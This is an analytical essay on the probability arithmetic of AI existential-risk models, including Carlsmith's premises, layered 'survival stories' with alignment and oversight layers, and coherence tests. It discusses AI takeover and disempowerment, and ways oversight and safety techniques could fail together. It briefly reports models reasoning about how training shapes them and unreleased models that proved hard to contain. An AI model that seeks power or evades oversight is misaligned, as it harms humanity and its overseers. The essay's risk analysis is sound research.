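Breaking the argument into premises shows where Carlsmith and Soares disagree. Their overall probabilities differ by a factor of 17. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.3 on feasibility, 2.7 on difficulty, and 4.75 on the step from deployment to catastrophe, so they disagree most about whether people would contain a failure once it had begun. Soares doubts that an AI system would often be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He also expects society to waste any warning it gets, as he thinks it did with the coronavirus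 pandemic. Carlsmith pointed out that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island provoked strong reactions, though they were much smaller disasters.

Soares objects to the method because people who want to seem reasonably uncertain put each step near 50%. The result for an argument with n steps is then about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these. Soares then assigned his own probabilities to the six premises (85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%) and got 69%, whereas his three-premise version had given 77%. He took the gap as a sign that he had not fully escaped the effect. His figures do contradict each other. He treated strong incentives as certain, so the difficulty premise must have the same probability in both versions, but he gave it 95% in one and 90% in the other.

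Carlsmith's two versions agree much better, at 4.6% and 5.1%. But this is weak evidence against the objection, because he was trying to make them consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. A fair test would be to give the two versions to different people.

In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires six premises to be true, so one false premise is enough for survival. Soares also objected to this structure, because he thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture is competent and takes alignment seriously. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers.

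Carlsmith replied that the result depends mainly on whether humanity needs all three conditions. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity is certain to survive when all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance when any is missing, the probability of survival is 46%, about twice Soares's result. Soares's AND gate can therefore understate the probability of survival, just as Carlsmith's can understate the probability of catastrophe.

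Doing both calculations is still worthwhile because comparing them can reveal mistakes that might go unnoticed in either one alone. Leaving other disasters aside, the probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%. Someone who gets 5% for catastrophe from one list and 22.5% for survival from the other has made a mistake in at least one of them.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, raised a related concern in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith asks whether humanity will avoid catastrophe, but Lifland would ask how it could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Under Carlsmith's premises, a world that reaches 2070 with dangerous systems barely under control counts as a success.

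### What is wrong with multiplying?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, named this kind of mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". Soares's example is an article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed the stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. The chain rule itself is exact, so if the six conditional probabilities are right, their product is too, and splitting a step into ten smaller ones can't change it. This defends the formula but answers only some of the criticism, because the critics make three separate complaints.

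#### Steps that are not necessary

The chain rule gives the probability that all the premises are true, which is lower than the probability of catastrophe if a catastrophe can also happen when one of them is false. For example, somebody might deploy a misaligned system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or a system might seek power without meeting the full APS definition. This complaint holds despite the defence, and Carlsmith accepts it, calling his estimates lower bounds.

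How much this matters depends on which premises a catastrophe could bypass. As Carlsmith told Soares, almost any story of this kind of catastrophe includes the last three, and his feasibility premise requires little. The premises a catastrophe could more easily bypass are therefore the ones about incentives and difficulty.

His figures allow a rough estimate of how much risk remains without strong incentives. He gives the difficulty premise a probability of 40% if incentives are strong and 35% without assuming either way, which implies 15% if they are not strong. If the later probabilities stay the same, catastrophes without strong incentives add half a percentage point to the total.

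The difficulty premise could leave out more risk, because it treats a matter of degree as a yes or no. If aligned systems are somewhat harder to build, but not much harder, the premise is false and the model counts no risk. Carlsmith's figures imply a 31% chance that the first two premises are true and this one is false. If one in six of those futures ended in catastrophe through carelessness, the total risk would double. Carlsmith mentioned cases where alignment is easy "but we mess up anyway", though he doubted that the omitted routes come close to half of the total risk.

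#### Later steps estimated without the earlier ones

The second complaint is that people who say they are conditioning on earlier steps don't actually do so. The chain rule gives the right answer only if the conditional probabilities are right. In the earlier example, where only some attackers have an AI capability, keeping the probability of every step at 0.5 understated the chance of completing five steps by a factor of about five.

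Soares argues that something similar should happen in a forecast. If one or two of its surprising stages have come true, then whatever led the forecaster to list them is probably right about the rest too. Carlsmith agreed, and in places he had already reasoned this way. He wrote that the probability of the damage premise "goes up a lot" once the premises before it are true. But he told Soares that he was thinking of revising his probability for the disempowerment premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might be more correlated than he had allowed.

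However, conditioning doesn't always raise the later probabilities. A trillion dollars of damage would be evidence that AI systems are dangerous and that precautions are weak, which makes disempowerment more likely. People would also react to the damage, with product recalls, new laws or an international ban, which makes disempowerment less likely. Anyone who expects the factors to rise towards 1 is assuming that the evidence outweighs the reaction. Soares and Carlsmith have this same disagreement about warnings, and multiplying the probabilities can't resolve it.

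Carlsmith recommends making a shared factor a separate premise. In the Trump case, he says, the forecaster should ask directly whether Trump is an unusually effective campaigner. For AI, he suggested three candidates: a fast takeoff, a generally incompetent civilization, and Yudkowsky being right about things in general. The first two would be common causes in the world. The third is a question of whose judgment to trust, which makes the parameters dependent on each other. Carlsmith thought that how easy alignment is has little to do with when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds, so he expected any correlation there to come mostly from the question of whose judgment to trust.

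#### Errors that affect every step

The third complaint is that the steps can share an error. If a modeller sets each of six probabilities 10% too low, their product is 47% too low. Reluctance to give any premise a very high probability has this effect, and Carlsmith lists it among the possible biases of his method. Again, the chain rule doesn't prevent such errors, which can go in either direction. A modeller who is too pessimistic about every step will overestimate the risk, and one who multiplies overly cautious probabilities for the conditions of survival will underestimate the chance of survival.

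Uncertainty shared across the premises can also change the result when there is no bias. Carlsmith's low, central and high settings give about 1%, 5% and 40%. Suppose the premises tend to be low together or high together, and give these three settings weights of 10%, 80% and 10%. The expected probability is then about 8%, because the high setting is about 35 percentage points above the central one, while the low setting is only about 4 points below it. Carlsmith did sample values for the premises from ranges, but noted that this missed some kinds of correlation.

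A modeller can also use too few steps. Carlsmith gives the example of a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Someone making a single overall guess could easily forget how many unlikely things the prediction requires. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he accepted that his estimate raises questions about multiple-stage fallacies, but he didn't think the solution was to give up decomposition.

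### Do the reviewers' estimates show the error?

Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for its six premises, and one critic of the method examined these estimates for evidence that people judge conditional probabilities badly. The estimates were positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, so reviewers who gave a high probability for one premise in a pair tended to give a high probability for the other. If the correlations were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

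But the 15 correlations are not independent, as the critic acknowledged. If the estimates for one premise correlate at 0.9 with those for each of two others, the estimates for those two must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. A few reviewers who are pessimistic about every premise can make most of the 15 correlations positive at once.

The way the calculation used Soares's answers made this worse. It took his three-premise figures and split each 95% equally among the premises it covered, which gave him 97% or 98% on each of the five premises after feasibility. When he estimated those five separately, he gave 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. The data therefore include a very pessimistic reviewer with five nearly identical values that he never chose, which raises the correlations among those premises.

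The main problem, which better data wouldn't solve, is that a correlation across people is weak evidence of how any one of them reasons. Suppose one reviewer gives every premise 90% and another gives every premise 30%, and each has correctly conditioned on the earlier premises. Across the two reviewers, the estimates for any two premises are perfectly correlated, though neither reviewer has made a mistake. A group of reviewers could also all ignore the earlier premises and show no correlation, if their opinions happened to vary at random from one premise to the next.

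Finding out whether a reviewer conditions badly requires questioning that reviewer. One could ask for the probability of disempowerment, then ask again on the supposition that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The 13 positive correlations fit the more modest conclusion that reviewers bring a general optimism or pessimism to every premise, which makes their numbers harder to pool.

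### What counts as an incentive?

Carlsmith gave the incentives premise 80% and Soares gave it 100%. Part of the difference may come from what they meant by it.

On a narrow reading, the premise is that people will want AI systems *because* they plan and understand power. Carlsmith intended a broader reading. In a footnote, he imagines a world where people want tables but can only build flammable ones. In his sense, there are incentives to build flammable tables, even if every buyer would prefer a fire-resistant one. Someone who expects customers to want obedient tools, but thinks the best tools will turn out to be planners, could reasonably answer 20% on the narrow reading and 90% on the broad one without changing any belief about the world.

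The definition of an APS system is also open to interpretation. Soares suspected that he meant a much weaker condition by "agentic planning" than Carlsmith did. He thought any AI that can design a machine for a particular real-world job must already be planning in pursuit of an objective. Almost every very capable system would then qualify, and it would be hard to doubt that people will have incentives to build one. Carlsmith was sympathetic, provided the planning was the kind that would give a system reason to seek power. Most of his remaining 20% was for futures in which specialised systems, or systems that don't plan in this sense, do the valuable work.

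A wider definition also changes the later premises, because it includes systems whose planning is narrow or brittle, and these are less likely to seek power. Raising only the incentives premise, from 80% to 100%, increases Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.4%. If the difficulty premise also falls to 35%, the value he gave without assuming strong incentives, the total is 5.6%. Most of the apparent increase came from using a wide definition for one premise and a narrow one for the next.

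The report states the premise in two ways. The introduction refers to incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but the version given a probability refers only to building them. A company could have good reason to build a system for its own research and little reason to release it. Carlsmith points out that one person can use the same interpretation throughout, but two people who disagree about a premise may be answering different questions.

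### What if the first two premises have come true?

By December 2026, a reader could reasonably put both feasibility and incentives close to 100%. AI systems have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and companies sell agents that make plans and act on them. AI systems also show signs of strategic awareness. Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that this model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will affect future models.

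Feasibility is still open to dispute, because Carlsmith required APS systems to come close to fully automating the tasks in question. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Whether today's systems qualify depends on which tasks one chooses. There is less room to doubt the demand for capable agents.

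If both premises are certain, the probabilities of the remaining four multiply to 9.9%, nearly twice the original estimate. This is right for someone who has learned only that the two premises are true. But anyone who knows this in 2026 also knows when the premises became true, what kind of systems are involved, and how developers have handled those systems. The later probabilities should take that into account.

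The arrival date by itself affects several premises. Carlsmith's 40% for difficulty covers every possible arrival date up to 2070, and he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. Early arrival removes most of that time. Soares said he would give much better odds if artificial general intelligence came after 2070. Early arrival also leaves more than four decades for damage and disempowerment to occur before 2070. A model with explicit dates can represent this effect better. On the other hand, researchers now have capable systems to study, and Carlsmith expected years of such work to help.

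A single piece of news can make one premise more likely and another less likely. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. This is evidence that alignment is difficult. But the companies have not released the models, which is some evidence of caution and would make the damage premise less likely.

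The next table shows how much the later premises matter. In every row, feasibility and incentives have probability 1, and damage and catastrophe have Carlsmith's values. The other figures are illustrative.

| Difficulty | Disempowerment | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (Carlsmith) | 40% (Carlsmith) | 9.9% |
| 60% | 50% | 18.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 4.9% |

In the last row, two of the six premises have come true, yet the overall probability is still slightly lower than at the start. A reader who updates only the premises that have visibly come true will always raise the estimate, because evidence about the harder premises is rarely a clear yes or no.

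### The Bentham's Bulldog exchange

The same argument resumed in 2026 over an estimate with five stages. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. He listed five things that might prevent this and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones had failed.

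| What might prevent catastrophe | Probability that it does |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% |
| Researchers solve alignment by better methods | 70% |
| A near-miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

Catastrophe requires all five stages to fail, and multiplying their failure probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that saying one is conditioning on something does not guarantee that one is.

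Harms's best evidence is a case of double counting, which readers can check in the text whatever they think about the danger of AI. The third stage applies only if ordinary training has already failed to make the AI safe. Yet one of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism at that stage is that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which is a central part of ordinary training. If better methods had only a 30% chance of working once ordinary training had failed, the total would rise from 2.6% to 6%.

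Part of the exchange was about the meaning of "RLHF". Strictly, the term means reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Harms had criticised the second stage by arguing that RLHF in this sense is a poor way to align an AI. A commenter called 1a3orn objected that Bentham's Bulldog was probably using the term for current alignment methods in general. Harms conceded that he should have considered this and added a note that much of his section might fail as a result. Another commenter, however, thought the usage was inconsistent.

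If "RLHF" stands for all current methods, Harms's case against the second stage is weaker, but his case against the third is stronger. The third stage may then count only methods that go beyond current ones. Training in varied environments and reading the model's written reasoning would in that case belong to the second stage, which has already failed by the time the third applies.

The shutdown stage may overlap with the first stage. Harms asked what the smallest sufficient warning would be, and Bentham's Bulldog suggested an AI committing a murder or running a lasting criminal enterprise. A system could do either without being superintelligent. If the resulting alarm stopped development, nobody would build superintelligence, so that future would belong in the first row. The fourth row should include only alarms that come after superintelligence exists, when a shutdown would presumably be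 harder.

Harms also broke the shutdown stage into five parts. The AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to unite against it, they have to win, and they have to keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each part has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about a third, well below the 60% that Bentham's Bulldog gave. Using a third in the model raises the total to 4.4%. But Harms criticises this technique elsewhere, and the same weakness applies here. People who have noticed a frightening AI are more likely to unite against it, so the later probabilities should be higher than a guess that ignores the earlier steps.

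His argument about omitted routes was stronger. A person could misuse an AI that obeys its owner, one hostile system could do enormous damage even if most others were safe, or people could gradually hand over control. Bentham's Bulldog had counted misuse separately, at about 8%, so his 2.6% was not an estimate of all catastrophic risk from AI.

Harms recommends replacing the five stages with two: we might not build superintelligence, and if we do, it might be fine. Bentham's Bulldog's estimates give a 2.9% probability of catastrophe if somebody builds it. Harms thinks anyone who puts that probability below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. The two-stage version would make this disagreement easier to see, but it would give no reason to prefer either figure. It would also have hidden the double counting, which Harms could find only because Bentham's Bulldog had listed his reasons for each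 stage separately.

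## Are the numbers in layered-defence models consistent with each other?

Bentham's Bulldog's five stages form a layered-defence model, in which any one of several safeguards is enough to prevent catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) presents a more general model of this kind, and several other philosophers have published commentaries on it. The model sorts the futures in which humanity survives AI into four "survival stories".

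| Story | How humanity survives | Main challenge, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Progress is fast, with talent and money behind it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Developers are in a race, so a ban needs worldwide agreement |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Scarce resources and human attempts at control lead to conflict |
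| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy humanity | Safety has to be nearly perfect for thousands of years, and most methods depend on fallible people or devices |

In this model, humanity survives if any one of the four layers works, whereas Soares thought that survival needs several things to go right together. The model covers a few thousand years. "Destruction" includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, but not a future in which AI systems govern and leave people free in their personal lives.

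Writing T, C, A and O for the four stories, the formula is

P(destruction) = P(T fails) × P(C fails given that T fails) × P(A fails given that T and C fail) × P(O fails given that T, C and A fail).

Cappelen and colleagues apply the chain rule to five imaginary forecasters, who each give a probability for every story on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed.

| Forecaster | T | C | A | O | Destruction |
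|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They reject the strong optimist's numbers as unreasonable, given the challenges, and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

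The products in the table are correct. Three accompanying statements are wrong, but none of the errors undermines the conclusion. First, the caption gives the risk as the product of the stories' probabilities of success, when it should use their probabilities of failure. This makes no difference for the moderate optimist, for whom success and failure are equally likely, but it would give the alignment fan a risk of 0.4%. Second, the text says that a forecaster who gives every story a 5% to 25% chance of success should put the risk between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power. Third, the text says that the optimist's chance of *survival* is 6,561 times the pessimist's. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.

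### Are the layers independent?

Cappelen and colleagues write that a layered defence depends partly on whether the holes in each layer are independent of those in the other layers. They also say that the challenges to each story are "structurally independent of challenges to other stories". The formula doesn't rely on this claim, because its factors are conditional probabilities. But the claim affects how people choose the numbers, because someone who believes it has no reason to lower the chance that oversight succeeds after supposing that alignment has failed.

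The paper contains evidence against the claim. Cappelen and colleagues concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight "overlap to some extent". Fallible people and devices can undermine either one, and AI systems in strategic conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to control. Both links make the layers more likely to fail together. Another of their examples has the opposite effect, because the early success of one safeguard makes the failure of another more likely. In 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city, so nobody feels the need for a ban, and by 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity.

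Shared failures can account for most of the risk in a layered model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Much weaker dependence also makes the first figure far too low, because a 1% chance of a condition that defeats every technique puts the risk at 1% or more.

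Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. They judged six of the techniques vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, in which a system behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. They suggested combining AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. They said this pair prevents almost all the failures, but in their table both are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. The table lists possible common causes of failure, but we can't use it to calculate how correlated the failures are, because it records whether a condition could defeat a technique and not how likely the condition is.

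### Grossi's overlapping layers

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) objects that some layers in the survival stories model contain one another. If AI becomes extremely powerful, people will probably use AI to oversee it, and that works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Grossi therefore divides oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI (O1) and methods that don't (O2). When alignment fails, O1 fails and only O2 is left.

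He illustrates this with an example from Cappelen and colleagues, in which a castaway can be saved by a boat from either of two companies. If the second company might learn of the castaway from the first company's boat, it is less likely to come when the first company sends nothing. A castaway who still gives the second company a 50% chance of coming is then too hopeful.

Grossi starts from the moderate optimist, who gives each layer an even chance and gets 6.25%. Being indifferent between the two kinds of oversight, he gives each a probability of 0.5 given that oversight works. He then removes O1's half of the 50% for oversight, which leaves a 25% chance that oversight works once alignment has failed. The risk becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%. He calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is an increase of 50%. (The added risk is a third of the *new* figure.)

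He then adds a third kind of oversight, which bans the research and so depends on the cultural plateau. If the three kinds are equally likely and only one still works when both the ban and alignment have failed, the chance of oversight falls to one in six and the risk rises to about 10.4%.

### Do his numbers fit together?

Grossi's premises can't all be true. Every probability in this check supposes that both plateaus have failed.

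1. Alignment has an even chance, so P(A) = 0.5.
2. Grossi sets P(O1 given A) = 1 and P(O1 given not-A) = 0. He presents the second as a consequence of the first, which it isn't, but it does follow from his definition of O1 as oversight that presupposes alignment. Together they mean that O1 occurs exactly when alignment succeeds, so P(O1) = 0.5.
3. O1 is one way for oversight to work, so P(O1 given O) = P(O1) / P(O) = 0.5 / P(O).
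4. Grossi sets P(O1 given O) = 0.5. Therefore P(O) = 1, and oversight is certain to work.
5. If oversight is certain, it also works whenever alignment fails, so P(O given not-A) = 1. Grossi's figure is 0.25.

Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 futures in which both plateaus fail, 50 have aligned AI and therefore O1. If those 50 are half of the futures in which oversight works, oversight must work in all 100, so the risk of destruction is zero on these premises.

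Grossi's mistake is halving the 50%. In the survival stories model, that number is the chance that oversight works *given that alignment has failed*. It already excludes O1, so halving it to remove O1 conditions on the failure of alignment twice.

A moderate optimist might, however, have reached 50% by thinking about oversight in general, without first supposing that alignment had failed. Grossi's objection then has force. The law of total probability says that the overall chance of oversight is an average of its chances with and without alignment, weighted by how likely each case is:

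P(O) = P(A) × P(O given A) + P(not-A) × P(O given not-A).

If P(A) and P(O) are both 0.5, then P(O given not-A) = 1 − P(O given A), and the risk of destruction is 12.5% × P(O given A). The risk therefore rises as oversight depends more on alignment.

| Assumption | Chance of oversight if alignment fails | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| The 50% already supposes that alignment has failed | 50% | 6.25% |
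| The 50% is an overall chance, and oversight works in 75% of the futures with aligned AI | 25% | 9.375% |
| The 50% is an overall chance, and oversight always works with aligned AI | 0% | 12.5% |
| Grossi's premises as stated | 100% | 0% |

A risk of 9.375% is possible only if aligned AI makes oversight likely rather than certain. Grossi is right that overlap raises the risk above the figure obtained by estimating the overall probability of oversight and then multiplying. With even odds, the increase can be anything up to a doubling, and his premises don't determine how much.

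The numbers in the version with three kinds of oversight conflict sooner. Given only that there is no technical plateau, there is a 50% chance that the ban succeeds and a 25% chance that it fails and alignment succeeds. Grossi says a successful ban is a form of oversight, so oversight that depends on the ban is twice as likely as oversight that depends on alignment, and he can't also treat the two as equally likely.

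Grossi's result also depends on how finely the safeguards are categorised. If O2 is split into human inspectors and hardware off-switches, and all three kinds of safeguard are equally likely, the same reasoning gives a risk of 8.3% instead of 9.375%. The result changes because he uses the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. Grossi notes that this principle is controversial.

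### Tests that don't need a catastrophe

Coherence tests can reveal contradictions like the one in Grossi's numbers without any evidence about AI, which makes them useful for events that have never happened. They rest on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses to test forecasts. A set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody who bets at the odds they imply can guarantee a profit. Grossi's equal split implies that oversight is certain to work, while his 25% implies an overall chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5%. Someone who acted on both would pay $1 for a ticket worth $1 if oversight works, and sell an identical ticket for 62.5 cents. The other party would make 37.5 cents whether or not oversight works.

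*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten consistency tests as formulas, including the law of total probability. To apply this law to a layered model with two events, A and O, an auditor asks a forecaster for P(A), P(O), P(O given A) and P(O given not-A) at separate times. P(A) and the two conditional probabilities together determine P(O), so the forecaster's answers are inconsistent if her direct answer for P(O) differs from that value.

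Another test uses the limits on a joint probability. As in any conjunctive model, the upper limit is the chance of the least likely event. The lower limit is the sum of the chances minus 1 for two events, or minus 3 for four events, and it is zero if the result is negative. The next table applies these limits to the estimates of a forecaster who judged each layer separately, asking only whether it would be enough if humanity needed it.

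| Chance that each layer fails | Product, assuming independence | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 60% | 90% |

Assuming that safeguards fail independently could make the optimist's product too low by a factor of 1,000, but the pessimist's by a factor of less than 1.4. A forecaster who cites many good safeguards as grounds for a tiny risk is therefore relying almost entirely on that assumption.

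A third test is to estimate the same quantity in two ways. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) did this with seven language models. Each model read a short set of records, such as the past accuracy of a news source, and estimated the probability of an event. In separate conversations, it also estimated the probability of each possible hidden state, such as the source being careful or careless, and the probability of the event given each state. By the law of total probability, the direct estimate should equal the average of the conditional estimates, weighted by the probabilities of the states. The average gap was under two percentage points for the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Several others had gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

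The exact answers to these problems were known, so Potash could check whether larger gaps between the two answers went with larger errors. They did within every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The answer built from parts was not reliably better than the direct one. Where Gemini 3.8 Flash's two answers were inconsistent, the direct one was usually further from the truth, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 the answer built from parts was worse on average. Someone whose four layers give 6% and whose direct guess is 20% should therefore re-examine both.

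Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, proposes a consistency test for estimates of AI risk. Arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound on the risk, while the survival stories give an upper bound because they cover only some routes to safety. If a forecaster's lower bound is above her upper bound, at least one of them is wrong. But the two bounds must refer to the same event over the same period. Carlsmith's estimate ends in 2070, while the survival stories run for thousands of years, which should make their figure higher. They also don't count as catastrophes some futures in which AI systems hold political power, though Carlsmith might, which should make their figure lower. So someone who accepts both Carlsmith's later estimate of over 10% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% may or may not be contradicting herself.

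Passing all these tests is no evidence that the numbers are right. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. The five imaginary forecasters are all coherent too, yet their risk estimates range from 0.01% to 65.6%. More coherent language models do tend to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested on stock returns. But Paleka and colleagues found that adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions did not make them more accurate. When a test fails, it is better to re-examine the reasoning than to adjust the numbers until they agree.

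The estimates in layered models are also hard to keep coherent, because every factor after the first involves a combination of events. Andrews and Sarkar found more contradictions once they added questions that linked two stocks or several days.

### The layer for everything else

Dung argues that the survival stories give only an upper bound because there are other ways to survive. His example is a future with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned, in which each keeps the others from taking over. This is hardly oversight, since nobody has to detect or disable anything. Cappelen and colleagues had treated this scenario as a limiting case of oversight, but in their reply to critics they agreed to count it as a fifth story.

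Cappelen and colleagues had already suggested a more general remedy: adding a layer for "other survival stories". Barrett and Baum's fault tree has similar catch-all nodes for other failures. If c is the chance that the extra layer works when the other four have failed, the moderate optimist's risk becomes 6.25% × (1 − c). This is below 5%, the level that Cappelen and colleagues call significant, when c exceeds 20%.

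Grossi shows how hard it is to choose c. If we again give the extra layer even odds, the risk halves to 3.125%. If that layer turns out to consist of four separate stories, giving each of them even odds cuts the risk to 0.39%, an eighth of the previous figure. Part of this drop comes from another fault of the principle of indifference. A forecaster who gave the whole layer 50% and then described it in more detail should give each story about 16%, because four 84% chances of failure multiply to about 50%. But this only makes her consistent with her original 50%, for which she had no basis.

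Dung argues that nobody can estimate the probability of a group of scenarios defined only as those nobody has thought of. He therefore says that adding a layer for them "is not a solution", even though it makes the list logically complete. Grossi adds that these unknown scenarios might affect the known ones, in which case the probabilities of the other four layers would also depend on what is in the fifth.

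Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound "in principle" but doubt that it is much too high. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. The host lists the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if the real reason were something else. But the host knows the usual reasons from seeing many guests cancel, whereas nobody has observed civilisations surviving powerful AI, and the list of four stories needed a fifth after one round of commentary. It would be more defensible to report 6.25% as the risk if nothing outside the four stories saves humanity, and to show how the figure changes with c.

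Even the upper bound holds only if each story would secure survival if it came true. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts this for risks that accumulate. AI systems of modest ability, spread through the economy, the military and government, could weaken many institutions until a shock makes them fail together, much as banks became fragile before the financial crisis. A technical plateau would not prevent that. If one in ten of the moderate optimist's plateau futures ended this way, the risk would rise from 6.25% to 11.25%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such a future isn't a technical plateau by their definition, since the AI systems were powerful enough to destroy humanity over a long period. The formula holds under that definition, but a forecaster who gave the technical plateau 50% because she expected progress to stall must now give it less.

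## What dependencies do models of AI-aided cyberattacks leave out?

To break into a company's network, an attacker has to get past every safeguard in a layered defence. Weaknesses shared by several safeguards matter here for the same reason as in the survival stories. But cyberattacks happen every day, so modellers have at least some data on the individual steps.

The most detailed models come from SaferAI, a research organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, has instead proposed a Bayesian network for judging whether AI has raised cyber risk above a threshold.

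### From a benchmark score to an annual loss

SaferAI's method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of attack scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into parameters.
3. Estimate the parameters for attackers who get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, which so far means benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each parameter changes as AI systems solve harder tasks.
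6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

Every scenario uses the same formula:

expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

The uplift from AI is the loss with AI divided by the baseline loss. In the cyber paper's most detailed scenario, criminal groups of about ten people attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. In the baseline, ten such groups each make 200 attempts a year, for a total of 2,000.

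A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Murray and colleagues kept nine of the hundreds of possible combinations, ranging from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state's best cyber unit. They dropped combinations that seemed unrealistic or repetitive, or in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference.

The steps of each attack come from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' observed behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It has 14 "tactics", such as initial access (getting into the network), privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's powers) and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others). The modellers include a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the attack, so they join the tactics with an AND gate. Within a tactic, an attacker may need several techniques to all work, may try several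 and need only one to work, or may have to choose just one to try.

These events are better supported than most events in the catastrophe models, because real attackers have done all of them. But the catalogue doesn't show how success at one tactic affects success at another, so the modellers supplied that part of the structure themselves.

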